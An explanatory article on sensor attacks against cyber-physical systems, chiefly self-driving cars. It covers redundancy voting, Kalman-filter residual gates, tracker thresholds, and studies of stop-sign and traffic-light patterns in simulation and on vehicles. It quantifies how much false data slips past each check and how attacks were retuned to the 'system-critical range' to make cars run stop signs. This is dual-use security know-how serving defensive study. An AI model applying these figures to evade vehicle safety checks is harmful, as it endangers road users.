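# Sensor attacks on cyber-physical systems: how cross-checks contain them, and when one compromised component is enough

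## From a false sensor reading to a physical accident: the stages and the checks

A cyber-physical system uses software to read sensors and move something physical. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) lists examples from single cars to smart grids and water distribution networks. Aircraft, drones and chemical plants are also cyber-physical systems. Anyone who corrupts the software's data or commands can do physical damage. In January 2000 an attacker broke into the controllers of sewage valves in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and flooded a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel with a million litres of sewage. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) cites the case among its reasons for studying control systems that stay reliable under attack.

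A sensor attack is any deliberate interference that makes a sensor, or the software reading it, report something false. An attacker can do this without breaking into the system, for example by transmitting counterfeit satellite signals or sticking a printed pattern on a road sign. Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks on vehicles, but the demonstrations often end once one component has given a wrong output. An accident takes more than one wrong output, because most machines do not act on a single raw reading. Later stages compare the reading with earlier readings, other sensors or a model of how the physical world behaves, and they often stop a false value from going further.

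### The path of one reading

A self-driving car approaching a stopped lorry receives perhaps 30 images, or frames, a second from its camera. In each frame, a detector, the model that finds and labels objects, should draw a box around the lorry. This stage is called perception, and it usually also uses radar and LiDAR, which measures distances by timing laser pulses. In parallel, localisation works out where the car is, typically by combining GPS, LiDAR scans matched to a map, and readings from an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation.

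A tracker then links detections from successive frames into a track, the path of one object, and estimates the lorry's speed from it. Prediction extends the track into the next few seconds. Planning picks a trajectory, here one in which the car brakes, and control turns it into brake and steering commands. How the car responds depends on its tyres, its mass and the road surface. The car's movement changes what the camera picks up next, so an error in one frame can grow or shrink in later frames. A test that includes this feedback is called a closed-loop test. Running a detector on recorded video leaves it out.

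Other systems have shorter paths from sensor to physical action. In a chemical reactor, a thermometer reading may go straight into a control program that sets a valve, with no detector or tracker in between.

### Component-level success and system-level effect

An attack has component-level success when the part under attack gives a wrong output, for example when a detector misses a sign in one image. It has a system-level effect when the whole machine does something wrong, such as running a stop line or colliding. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in the survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), call the gap between the two the "AI-to-system semantic gap". They explain that a missed object may still be far enough away for emergency braking to work once the detector finds it, or the tracker may keep track of the object through the missed frames. In their trial runs with attacks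 on stop signs, component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

Few researchers had measured the system-level effects of attacks when Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues reviewed the literature for *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They looked for papers in which an attack on a learned model led to a system-level failure, which they define as a departure of the vehicle's behaviour from its functional or safety requirements. Their search returned 9,748 papers, a filter by publication venue left 1,125, and three reviewers narrowed these to 21. The venue filter makes this a poor estimate of how rare such work is, but 21 papers is still a small base for claims about accidents.

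### Voting, and why an attacker is not a random fault

The oldest check is redundancy. A designer installs several sensors that measure the same quantity, and the system uses the value most of them agree on. The correct sensors must outnumber the wrong ones, so a system needs at least 2f + 1 sensors to outvote f wrong ones, which means three sensors for one fault and five for two.

Physical sensors never agree exactly, so the vote needs a tolerance. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, treats each reading as an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie inside at least n − f of the intervals, and the output is the smallest interval that covers all such points. Suppose three thermometers give 98–102, 99–103 and 140–144 degrees, and the designer allows for one fault. Two intervals overlap between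 99 and 102, which becomes the output. The third interval does not touch it, so the software can mark that thermometer as faulty. (A sensor that fails by reporting an absurdly wide interval is harder to contain. Unless the designer can put a limit on the width, tolerating one such sensor takes four units.)

If an attacker now changes the second reading to 141–145, the same procedure outputs 141–144 and marks the one accurate thermometer as faulty. The arithmetic is still correct, but the designer allowed for only one wrong sensor and there are now two.

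Voting among redundant sensors assumes that most of them are correct, which is often reasonable for random faults. If each of three units fails independently with a probability of one in a thousand during some period, the chance that two or more fail together is about three in a million, and they would also have to fail in the same direction to win the vote. Marzullo's method explicitly assumes that sensors fail independently. An attacker removes that independence, because interference that works on one unit will probably work on its identical neighbour, and whoever controls both can pick errors that agree. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) therefore rates extra sensors as useful against random attacks but ineffective against an attacker who knows the particular sensor. It recommends using different kinds of sensors and algorithms to guard against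 common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent units wrong together.

Fawzi and colleagues make the same point about the mathematics of fault detection. Engineers usually assume that disturbances are bounded or follow a known probability distribution, but neither assumption holds when an attacker chooses the disturbance. Classical methods also tend to need a separate test signal for each way the system can fail. If any 5 of 20 sensors may be under attack, there are 15,504 possible combinations.

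They therefore assume nothing about the size or pattern of the false values and limit only the number of sensors under attack. They show that, for linear systems, software cannot guarantee a correct reconstruction of the physical state once half of the sensors are compromised. Suppose the true state and some false state would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. An attacker who controls q of these can set them to the values that fit the false state. The readings are then equally consistent with the true state and these q sensors falsified, or with the false state and the other q falsified, and no algorithm can tell which is the case. Correct reconstruction therefore requires any two states to differ on more than 2q sensors, so q must be less than half of the total. For almost all linear systems, this limit can be reached, so a system with five sensors can tolerate attacks on two.

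*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) calls this limit too conservative and reports that reconstruction can succeed with more than half of the sensors under attack if the system is sparsely observable (roughly, if the remaining sensors still determine the state). Fawzi and colleagues' argument shows that this cannot be guaranteed against every attack. At most, it can hold against attackers who do not choose the worst errors available to them, and a defense that relies on this is weak.

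### Comparison across frames: the tracker

A camera-based system can also check a detection against earlier frames. Detectors often make mistakes even without an attacker, so trackers use two thresholds to filter them out. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe both in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. The hit count, H, is the number of consecutive detections the tracker needs to create a track. The reserved age, R, is the number of consecutive missed frames after which it deletes a track. A common recommendation is to set H to 0.2 seconds' worth of frames and R to 2 seconds' worth, or H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames a second.

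An attacker who wants to erase an object that the car is already tracking must therefore make the detector miss it 60 times in a row. One correct detection restarts the count. If the attack works on each frame independently with probability 0.9, the chance of 60 successes in a row is about 0.2%, and at 0.98 it is about 30%. Jia and colleagues concluded that such an attack needs a success rate above 98%, which no attack published by 2019 had reached. The best road test they cite reached 72%. Frames are not independent, however, since a pattern that fools the detector from one angle tends to fool it from nearly the same angle a thirtieth of a second later. Long runs of successes are therefore more likely than this calculation suggests.

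The protection is also weaker against some attacks than others. A faking attack, which makes the system register an object that is not there, needs only six false detections in a row. If each frame has a 0.9 chance of a false detection, a given run of six succeeds about 53% of the time. A hiding attack is also easier if it begins before the car has a track of the object, because one missed detection in every six frames is enough to prevent the six consecutive detections needed to start a track. The timing of an attack therefore matters at least as much as its average success rate.

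Whether missed frames delete a track also depends on the settings. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) compares several pairs of H and R, including H = 3 and R = 5 from the open-source driving software Autoware.AI, and H = 4 and R = 40 from a research tracker. Ten missed frames in a row delete a track under the first pair but not under the second. With a long reserved age, however, the car keeps reacting for a while to objects that have really left.

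### Comparison with a physical model: the Kalman filter

Trackers and localisers also check each measurement against the value expected from physics. They usually use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts a state and then corrects the prediction with each measurement, giving less weight to more uncertain measurements. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found it in 14 of 18 recent robotics papers on locating a vehicle with several sensors. In the self-driving designs they studied, localisation alone is responsible for detecting that the car is leaving the road, so even a perfect obstacle detector would not make up for a localisation error.

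In one dimension the filter needs only a few lines. Let x₀ be the last estimate of the car's position along one axis and P₀ its variance, the square of a typical error. Motion sensors report that the car has since moved a distance d, and the prediction step adds some uncertainty Q for the movement:

x = x₀ + d

P = P₀ + Q

Then a position measurement z arrives with variance R. The difference r = z − x is the residual. The correction step moves the estimate by a fraction K of the residual, called the gain, and reduces the variance:

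K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K·r

new variance = (1 − K)·P

This R is the variance of the measurement, in square metres. The literature also uses R for the tracker's reserved age, which is unrelated.

Before correcting, most filters test the residual. Its expected variance is S = P + R, and the filter accepts the measurement only if

r² / S ≤ 3.841

and otherwise discards it or gives it less weight. The number comes from the chi-square distribution. In Palomar College's *Critical Values for Chi-Square (Table)* it is the 5% value for one degree of freedom, which means that an honest sensor with normally distributed noise fails the test one time in twenty.

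Take P and R both equal to 0.01 square metres, a typical error of 10 centimetres each. Then S is 0.02, the largest r² that passes is 0.0768, and the largest residual that passes is about 0.28 metres. The gain is one half, so the filter absorbs half of the error and the estimate moves by about 14 centimetres. How much an attacker can get through depends on the two variances:

| P (m²) | R (m²) | Largest residual that passes (m) | Gain K | Resulting shift (m) |
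|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

When the prediction is uncertain (large P), the gate widens and the filter absorbs a larger share of the error, which is how GPS can come to dominate an estimate that also draws on other sensors. A stricter threshold would narrow the gate but reject more genuine readings. The looser 1% threshold, 6.635, would reject fewer genuine readings, but an error of 0.36 metres in the first row of the table would then pass.

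A shift of 14 centimetres is seldom dangerous by itself. But the test checks each reading separately against a prediction that already includes any earlier error, so several small errors in the same direction can each pass. Meanwhile, measurements from uncompromised sensors pull the estimate back, and the outcome depends on whether they or the false readings have the stronger effect.

*Towards Resilient UAV* (2019), which applies the test to drones, notes that a statistic below the threshold means only that the defender lacks enough evidence to believe an attack is under way. It is not evidence that the data are genuine. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) adds that statistics computed only from accepted measurements depend on the gate as well as the sensor. With normally distributed noise and the 3.841 threshold, the accepted residuals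 have only about three quarters of the true variance, so an engineer who monitors them will underestimate the sensor's noise.

### Different sensors and independent safety functions

A check against a different kind of sensor avoids the weakness of identical units. If an attack removes a car from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect it. Combining several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. As with identical units, two sensors can reveal a disagreement but cannot settle it by vote, because outvoting one wrong sensor takes three. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which sensor to trust, or which mistake is worse, and an attacker who knows the rule can target the trusted sensor. Fusion is also less effective against an attacker who deceives both sensors at once, as Tsai and colleagues point out.

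An independent safety function watches for one dangerous condition and responds by putting the system into a safe state, such as a stopped car or a plant that has shut down. It does not try to find out which reading is right. Marzullo's example is a pressure vessel whose relief valve must be open whenever the pressure exceeds a ceiling. If the ceiling is 10 bar and the sensor gives a range of 9.8 to 10.3 bar, no rule can open the valve exactly when it should. Marzullo would open it if any value in the range exceeds the ceiling and accept that it will sometimes open unnecessarily. This approach works only where a safe state exists, and an aircraft in flight cannot just stop. It also gives an attacker an easy way to cause needless shutdowns.

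Whether the checks are independent of one another also needs to be verified. In the architecture that Tsai and colleagues propose, a verified fallback module takes over when a detector flags the primary one. A false reading that stays under the detector's threshold leaves the primary module in control, however good the fallback is. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* avoids this dependence on detection, at least in theory. When the data fit several possible states, its control scheme is designed to keep the system safe without first choosing one.

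### Following errors through the whole system

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) put these pieces together for self-driving cars, ground robots and drones in *SoK*, another systematisation of knowledge. They selected 121 papers, most of them from 2015 to 2025, and drew each attack as a path through their System Error Propagation Graph. The nodes are physical attacks, component errors and physical consequences such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to spread to the next node, such as "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion".

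Every node also has attributes. Precision is how exactly the attacker controls the error. Continuity, or persistence, is how reliably the error recurs from frame to frame, and an attack that works on fewer than 90% of frames scores medium at most. Intensity is how much the error stands out from ordinary faults. Distance is how close the false or missing object is to the victim vehicle, which matters because a phantom object far down the road doesn't force the vehicle to brake immediately. Other attributes are whether the victim is moving and whether the error changes over time.

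Zhang and colleagues give the example of a fake vehicle that an attacker injects into LiDAR data. On the direct path, the fake must appear close ahead to trigger hard braking, but injecting it at less than about 5 metres is difficult against modern sensors. On a second path, the fake appears at medium range and moves. The tracker turns it into a steady track, prediction extends the track into the car's lane, and the planner brakes for a conflict that exists only in the forecast. The tracker suppresses brief errors, but it makes a persistent error like this one more convincing. Zhang and colleagues include these effects in their rules, where tracking can raise an error's continuity from medium to high and prediction can turn a medium distance into a close one.

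Details of the software can also stop an attack that works in theory. Some researchers had induced false movement predictions for a parked car. Zhang and colleagues argue that this attack would have no prediction to falsify in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, because Apollo may skip prediction for objects that are not moving fast enough.

Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that fuses sensors, so it is unknown whether the other 55 would work against one. Since fusion generally makes attacks on a single sensor harder, the published success rates of those 55 probably overstate the danger to a car that uses it and better reflect the danger to vehicles that rely on one camera.

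The graph is qualitative, and two experts draw it by hand for each attack and then reconcile their versions. Fifteen vehicle security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. A favourable review confirms that a graph represents its paper faithfully, but not that the attack would work on a road.

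Zhang and colleagues also left out end-to-end driving, in which a single model maps sensor inputs directly to steering and braking. In 2022, Shen, Wang and colleagues described such designs as demonstrations only, but Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues now list Openpilot, a driver-assistance system for consumer cars, among the end-to-end examples. Such a car may have no separate tracker or residual test whose thresholds an analyst could look up, and a path drawn for a modular system does not apply to it.

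## Hiding a stop sign from a self-driving system

Stop signs are the most common target of hiding attacks on self-driving cars. The attacker puts a printed pattern on the sign so that the detector misses it. Until 2023, researchers scored these attacks by the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Ningfei Wang, Yunpeng Luo and colleagues instead fed the detector's errors into a complete driving system and counted how often the car ran the stop sign, which it never did under the published sign attacks they tested.

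### Five attacks and a simulated car

Wang and colleagues chose the most effective published attacks on four detectors. Three were versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and the fourth was Faster R-CNN, which is usually slower but more accurate. They tested two attacks on YOLO v3 and one on each of the others. Nobody had released code for these attacks, so they rebuilt two of the three methods and obtained sign images from the inventors of the third. One rebuilt attack fooled its detector in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, close to the 63.5% its inventors had reported.

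The team printed the signs at full size, stood them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. Earlier researchers had moved the camera straight towards the sign, although a car in its lane never approaches a sign that way. The team divided the distance into nine bands and measured the detection rate in each from at least 400 frames.

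A driving simulator then used these rates. Whenever the simulated car had the sign in view, the software randomly kept or dropped the detection at the rate measured for that distance. The rest of the driving system consisted of a tracker based on a Kalman filter, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from Openpilot. The car approached at 25, 30 or 35 mph, the usual speeds on American roads with stop signs, and made ten runs per setting from varying starting points. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

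The most effective of the five attacks had a component-level success rate of 71.2%, and the average was about 45%. But wherever the car reliably stopped for a clean sign, it also stopped for the attacked sign in every run.

The 71.2% is itself less impressive than it looks. It is a plain average over the nine distance bands, and YOLO v2 did not detect even a clean sign in the five bands beyond 20 metres. Each of those bands still counts as a complete or almost complete success for the attack. If the misses for a clean sign are averaged in the same way, the result is 66.4%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points. The other detectors show how much of each score comes from ordinary weakness at long range:

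| Detector | Attack | Clean sign missed | Attacked sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 0% | 5.2% |

### Stopping distance and the critical range

A car that brakes from speed v with a constant deceleration a needs a time of v/a to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers a distance of

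d = v² / 2a

Wang and colleagues worked with two decelerations, 6 m/s² for the hardest braking and 3.4 m/s² for gentler braking. The formula gives these stopping distances:

| Speed | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 20 m | 36 m |

Any delay before the brakes respond comes on top. At 35 mph, a tenth of a second adds about 1.6 metres.

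To make the car run the sign, an attacker has to keep the sign out of the tracker's list of objects until the car is within its braking distance, about 15 metres from the line at 30 mph. The published attacks fell far short of this. Under the SIB attack on YOLO v3, for example, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. With Apollo's settings, the tracker deletes a track after six consecutive misses, and the chance that any given six frames are all misses is less than one in a million. The attack hid the sign completely beyond 25 metres, but the detector seldom found an unaltered sign at that range either.

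The attack therefore matters only between the farthest distance at which the detector can recognize a clean sign and the car's stopping distance. Farther away, the detector would miss even a clean sign. Any closer, a car that has not yet braked cannot stop before the line, even if its camera detects the sign. Wang and colleagues call this the system-critical range. It depends on the car's speed, brakes, camera and detector as much as on the attack, so the same printed sign can endanger one car but not another.

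In some settings, this range does not exist. YOLO v2 cannot detect a clean sign beyond 20 metres, and a car travelling at 35 mph needs 20 metres to stop, so it may run the sign even without an attack. The later comparisons therefore exclude YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The finding that no published attack caused a violation applies only to the remaining settings.

### Attacks designed around the critical range

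The published attacks had aimed to work over a broad span of distances, without regard to where the car has to make its decision. Wang and colleagues rebuilt three of them to concentrate on the critical range, and to reflect how large a sign actually appears to a car during its approach. They printed and filmed the new signs in the same way and repeated the simulation:

| Detector | Speed | Violations, published attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
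|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average. The overall component-level scores rose much less, for example from 71.2% to 87.8% for YOLO v2. Within the critical range, the same attack's score rose from 33.1% to 84.6%.

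A higher speed helps the attacker because the car must start braking farther from the sign, where the sign is small in the image and easier to hide. At 35 mph, the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had to hide the sign until the car was about 20 metres away, and it succeeded in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph, it had to hide the sign until the car was 10 metres away, but it succeeded in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and the car always stopped. A further modified version hid the sign in 42.1% of frames in that range and caused the single violation in ten runs shown in the table.

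The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had a lower average success rate than the published attack on YOLO v2 (62.3% versus 71.2%) but was more dangerous. It made the car run the stop sign in every trial at 35 mph, while the published attack never did so at the one speed where the comparison was fair.

The zero does not extend to every hiding attack. Wang and colleagues also tested a published pattern, printed on a T-shirt, that hides the pedestrian wearing it. The original pattern led to collisions in about 47% of runs, including all runs with YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. A redesigned version raised the average to about 82%. They list no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions may have happened because the detector finds people too late even without the pattern.

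### Tracker settings and braking strength

Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLO v5 test at 35 mph with three pairs of tracker settings (hit count H and reserved age R) and both braking strengths:

| H, R | Published attack, 3.4 m/s² | Published attack, 6 m/s² | Redesigned attack, 3.4 m/s² | Redesigned attack, 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3, 5 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
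| 4, 40 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With gentler braking, violations occurred even with the published attack, so the original result of zero violations depends on a car that brakes hard. But a car braking at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 metres to stop, and at that distance YOLO v5 detects a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames. The results don't include a test of a clean sign with gentle braking, so it is unclear how many of these violations the attack caused.

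The tracker settings made little difference. Ten runs per cell are too few to rank the trackers, since 20% and 50% are only two runs and five. More surprisingly, a reserved age of 40 frames did not stop the redesigned attack. At 20 frames a second, the rate Wang and colleagues use in their calculations, the tracker would keep the track of a lost sign for two seconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels 31 metres. But this helps only if the tracker has already created a track. Between 20 and 25 metres, the redesigned attack leaves about 6.6% of detections intact, so any given sequence of four frames has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of containing a detection in every frame.

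The simulation dropped detections at random, so, like these calculations, it ignores how misses cluster on a real road. Clustering helps a weak attack, but it could hurt a strong one, whose few failures might occur close enough together to create a track. The simulation could therefore overestimate or underestimate an attack's success.

Ten runs is also a small sample. If the true violation rate in some setting were 26%, all ten runs would be free of violations about one time in twenty. The zero-violation results are more convincing together, since they recur across detectors and speeds. Wang and colleagues also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and left tests on real vehicles and cross-checks with other sensors to future work.

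### Closed-loop and on-vehicle tests since 2025

Researchers have since run more tests that judge attacks by how the vehicle behaves. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), for example, measures lane infractions, route deviation and route completion in the CARLA simulator.

Attacks that fake a stop sign show a similar gap between fooling the detector and stopping the car. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares several ways of making a car stop for a stop sign that is not there. In end-to-end tests, none of the earlier attacks stopped the car, but the paper's new attack stopped it every time. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carry the attack patterns. Several of these attacks often made the model report a stop sign, yet the car did not stop, and the paper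 leaves the reason to future work.

In the most direct follow-up, *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attached a pattern from the redesigned attack to a stop sign on a private road and filmed it from an approaching vehicle. The pattern had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and hid it in all frames between 8 and 4. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier measurements, in which attacks worked best at long range. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their camera, which could not resolve the pattern from far away. A car travelling at 25 mph with that camera would have a clear view of the sign for 8 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, before the pattern took effect. At 20 frames a second, the camera would capture 14 frames in that time, and by the stopping-distance argument the car should stop.

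In the closed-loop simulation, though, the undefended car often failed to stop safely for the attacked sign. It stopped safely for a clean sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, but with the attacked sign its performance worsened rapidly as speed rose. At 40 km/h (25 mph), it missed more than half of its stops with one version of the pattern and more than a tenth with the weakest. The pattern presumably took effect at a longer range in the simulator than on the road. The effect of speed agrees with the 2023 result, but the exact rates are weak evidence about a real car.

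Wu and colleagues also tested a defense that constantly changes which detectors it runs. One version switches on only when a tracked sign suddenly disappears. It prevented all missed stops at speeds up to 35 km/h, but at 40 km/h the car still missed a stop on rare occasions, when it had too few frames to establish a track. The researchers acknowledge that this version may never switch on if the pattern already hides the sign when the sign first comes into view.

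*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a much cruder simulated car, which brakes once the detector's confidence passes a threshold. The car drove past an attacked stop sign at 85 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s², it would have needed about 46 metres to stop, more than double the distance at 35 mph. The result shows that an attack can succeed against a fast car with a simple braking rule, but it is weak evidence about ordinary approaches to a stop sign.

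Tests on physical vehicles raise a different problem, which is what happens when the detector loses a sign it has already found. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, used a small-scale car and started the attack only after it had a stable detection, during the critical braking phase. The car braked in time at 30 of 30 clean signs but at only 5 of 30 attacked ones. The outcome depended on how long the attack lasted:

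| Duration of attack | Frames without a detection | Failed stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1 s | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3 s | 48–58 | 100% |

Hiding the sign for half a second at the right moment was thus enough to make half of the stops fail, although late braking also counted as a failure. In preliminary trials, patterns covering 30% or 60% of the sign never prevented a stop, because the detector still found the sign occasionally and the controller could add up these detections. Only patterns covering at least 90% worked. These leave so little of the sign visible that their design may matter less than how much they cover.

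The strongest evidence from a full-size vehicle concerns traffic lights. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed printed patterns under traffic lights at a test site in Karlsruhe to make the detector report green instead of red. Their self-driving car, based on an Audi Q5, compared detections with earlier frames, the light's expected position and a map. These checks stopped several kinds of attack. The system filtered out detections of lights that did not exist and treated the state of a missing light as unknown. Where several lights applied to the car, attacking one failed because the correct detection of another took precedence.

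At junctions with a single light, the attack sometimes made the system detect a red light as green under cloud, but never under a bright, clear sky. When it did, at medium distances the car kept its speed and ran the red light. Closer than 7 metres, the system sometimes detected the correct colour and then lost it again, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking fully. Below 2 metres, the system consistently detected red, but the car stopped past the stop line, inside the junction. By the formula above, a car braking at 6 m/s² can stop within 7 metres only from 33 km/h or less, and within 2 metres only from about 18 km/h or less.

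The test by Pavlitska and colleagues shows that such a failure is possible on a real car, but not how likely it is, because they give no success rates. It also shows that detection can still matter inside the stopping distance. A car that has not begun to brake is already too close to stop in time, but one that is braking can release the brakes if it stops detecting the red light. The switching back and forth was also a hazard in itself.

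Some vehicles have none of these checks. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane lines in front of a small single-camera robot car. A model computed a steering target from each image, and a simple controller turned it directly into a steering command. The car had no tracker or second sensor, so an error in the model's output immediately became a steering error. Over ten runs, the false lines shifted the steering by a little over a third as much as overwriting the commands did. The car moved at only 1 to 2 metres a second, and the experiment measured the change in steering, so the result does not show how often a road car would leave its lane.

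A roadside sign gives the attacker only a few seconds, because the car keeps getting closer. *Beyond Crash* (2026) avoids this limit by displaying the patterns on a second vehicle that drives ahead of the victim. The second vehicle can keep its distance, so the victim may never reach a point where the pattern stops working. In simulation, the attack led the victim to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers also tested the method on a small physical car.

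## Traffic-sign recognition in four production cars

Most of the simulated stop-sign tests ran on open-source driving software, whose detector and tracker settings anyone can look up. Cars on sale use closed software, so an outsider can only put a sign in front of the car and watch what happens. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this with four car models from leading US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Nearly all of their attacks failed. They also found that three of the cars have a memory for signs, which makes it harder to hide a sign from the car and easier to fake one.

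### Thirty combinations

Ningfei Wang, who had led the 2023 stop-sign simulation, also led this study. The team borrowed or rented the cars, all from model year 2023 or 2024. By agreement with the manufacturers, they reveal only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed limits, and C2 recognizes both, so there are five functions to attack.

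The team assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the car's software and so prepares a pattern against a public detector, hoping it also works on the car's closed one. Researchers call this a transfer attack. The team rebuilt the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests (RP2, SIB and FTE). They prepared each attack once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which produced six patterns and, with five functions to attack, 30 combinations.

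The researchers tested each combination three times on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph, the speed limit there. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a 25 mph sign. These cars show a new speed limit only from the point where it applies. All the cars displayed unaltered signs in every run.

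| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Twenty-eight combinations failed in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. But the ranking of the attacks also changed. FTE had the highest published success rate, and its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car, but it fooled none of these four.

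The two combinations that worked both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, and one of them used RP2, nominally the weakest attack. The low overall success rate therefore understates the risk for C2, which missed the stop sign with two of the six patterns. The same attacks failed against C2's speed-limit function. Wang and colleagues could not establish why, but they suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned detection differently for different signs, or that cars may run older detectors because new ones take years to reach production.

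With only three runs per combination, chance could strongly affect the results. An attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail all three runs about one time in twenty, and an attack with a true rate of 37% would succeed in all three equally often. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it includes every car sold by the five candidate brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four.

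The tests also checked only the dashboard display. A missing symbol there is closer to an accident than a sign missed in a single camera frame, but a driver watching the road can still see the sign and brake.

### A memory that lasts until the car has passed

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so badly. They parked each car facing a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where it had stood. If the software no longer stored the sign, a stop sign should already have vanished from the display, and a speed limit should never appear.

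C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign in every trial, even when it had been visible for one second and gone for sixty. The stop symbol disappeared, or the new speed limit appeared, when the car passed the place where the sign had been. The team concluded that these systems store a sign's type and location and clear the record only once the car has passed, a behavior they call spatial memorization. C1 did not show this behavior in any trial.

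A tracker typically drops a lost object within three seconds, but these cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute. Nobody tested longer periods, so the claim that the memory holds regardless of time is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

Keeping the record of a detected sign makes sense when a lorry blocks the camera's view of a real sign, or when the sign leaves the picture just before the car reaches it. But in these trials the car stood still, facing the place where the sign had been, and the software apparently did not count a minute without a sign there as evidence against its earlier detection.

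The memory may explain some of the 28 failures, but not all. C1 resisted all six patterns without a memory, and the only function that any pattern fooled, C2's stop-sign recognition, had one. Perhaps most of the patterns did not work on the closed detectors. The display doesn't reveal whether this is so, because it looks the same whether the detector found the sign once or in every frame. Wang and colleagues call the memory only a potential major factor.

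### Every moment or any moment

With such a memory, a faking attack has to succeed only once, while a hiding attack has to succeed whenever the software could detect and store the sign. If the hiding attack fails once, the software keeps the sign in memory for the rest of the approach.

Suppose there are m such moments, and the attack succeeds at them with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₘ. If the moments are independent, then

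chance of hiding = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

chance of faking = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

With ten moments and an 80% success rate at each, hiding a sign works in about 11% of approaches (0.8¹⁰), because it must succeed at all ten. Faking a sign fails only if all ten attempts fail, which happens about once in ten million approaches. To work half the time, a hiding attack needs a 93% success rate at each moment, while a faking attack needs less than 7%.

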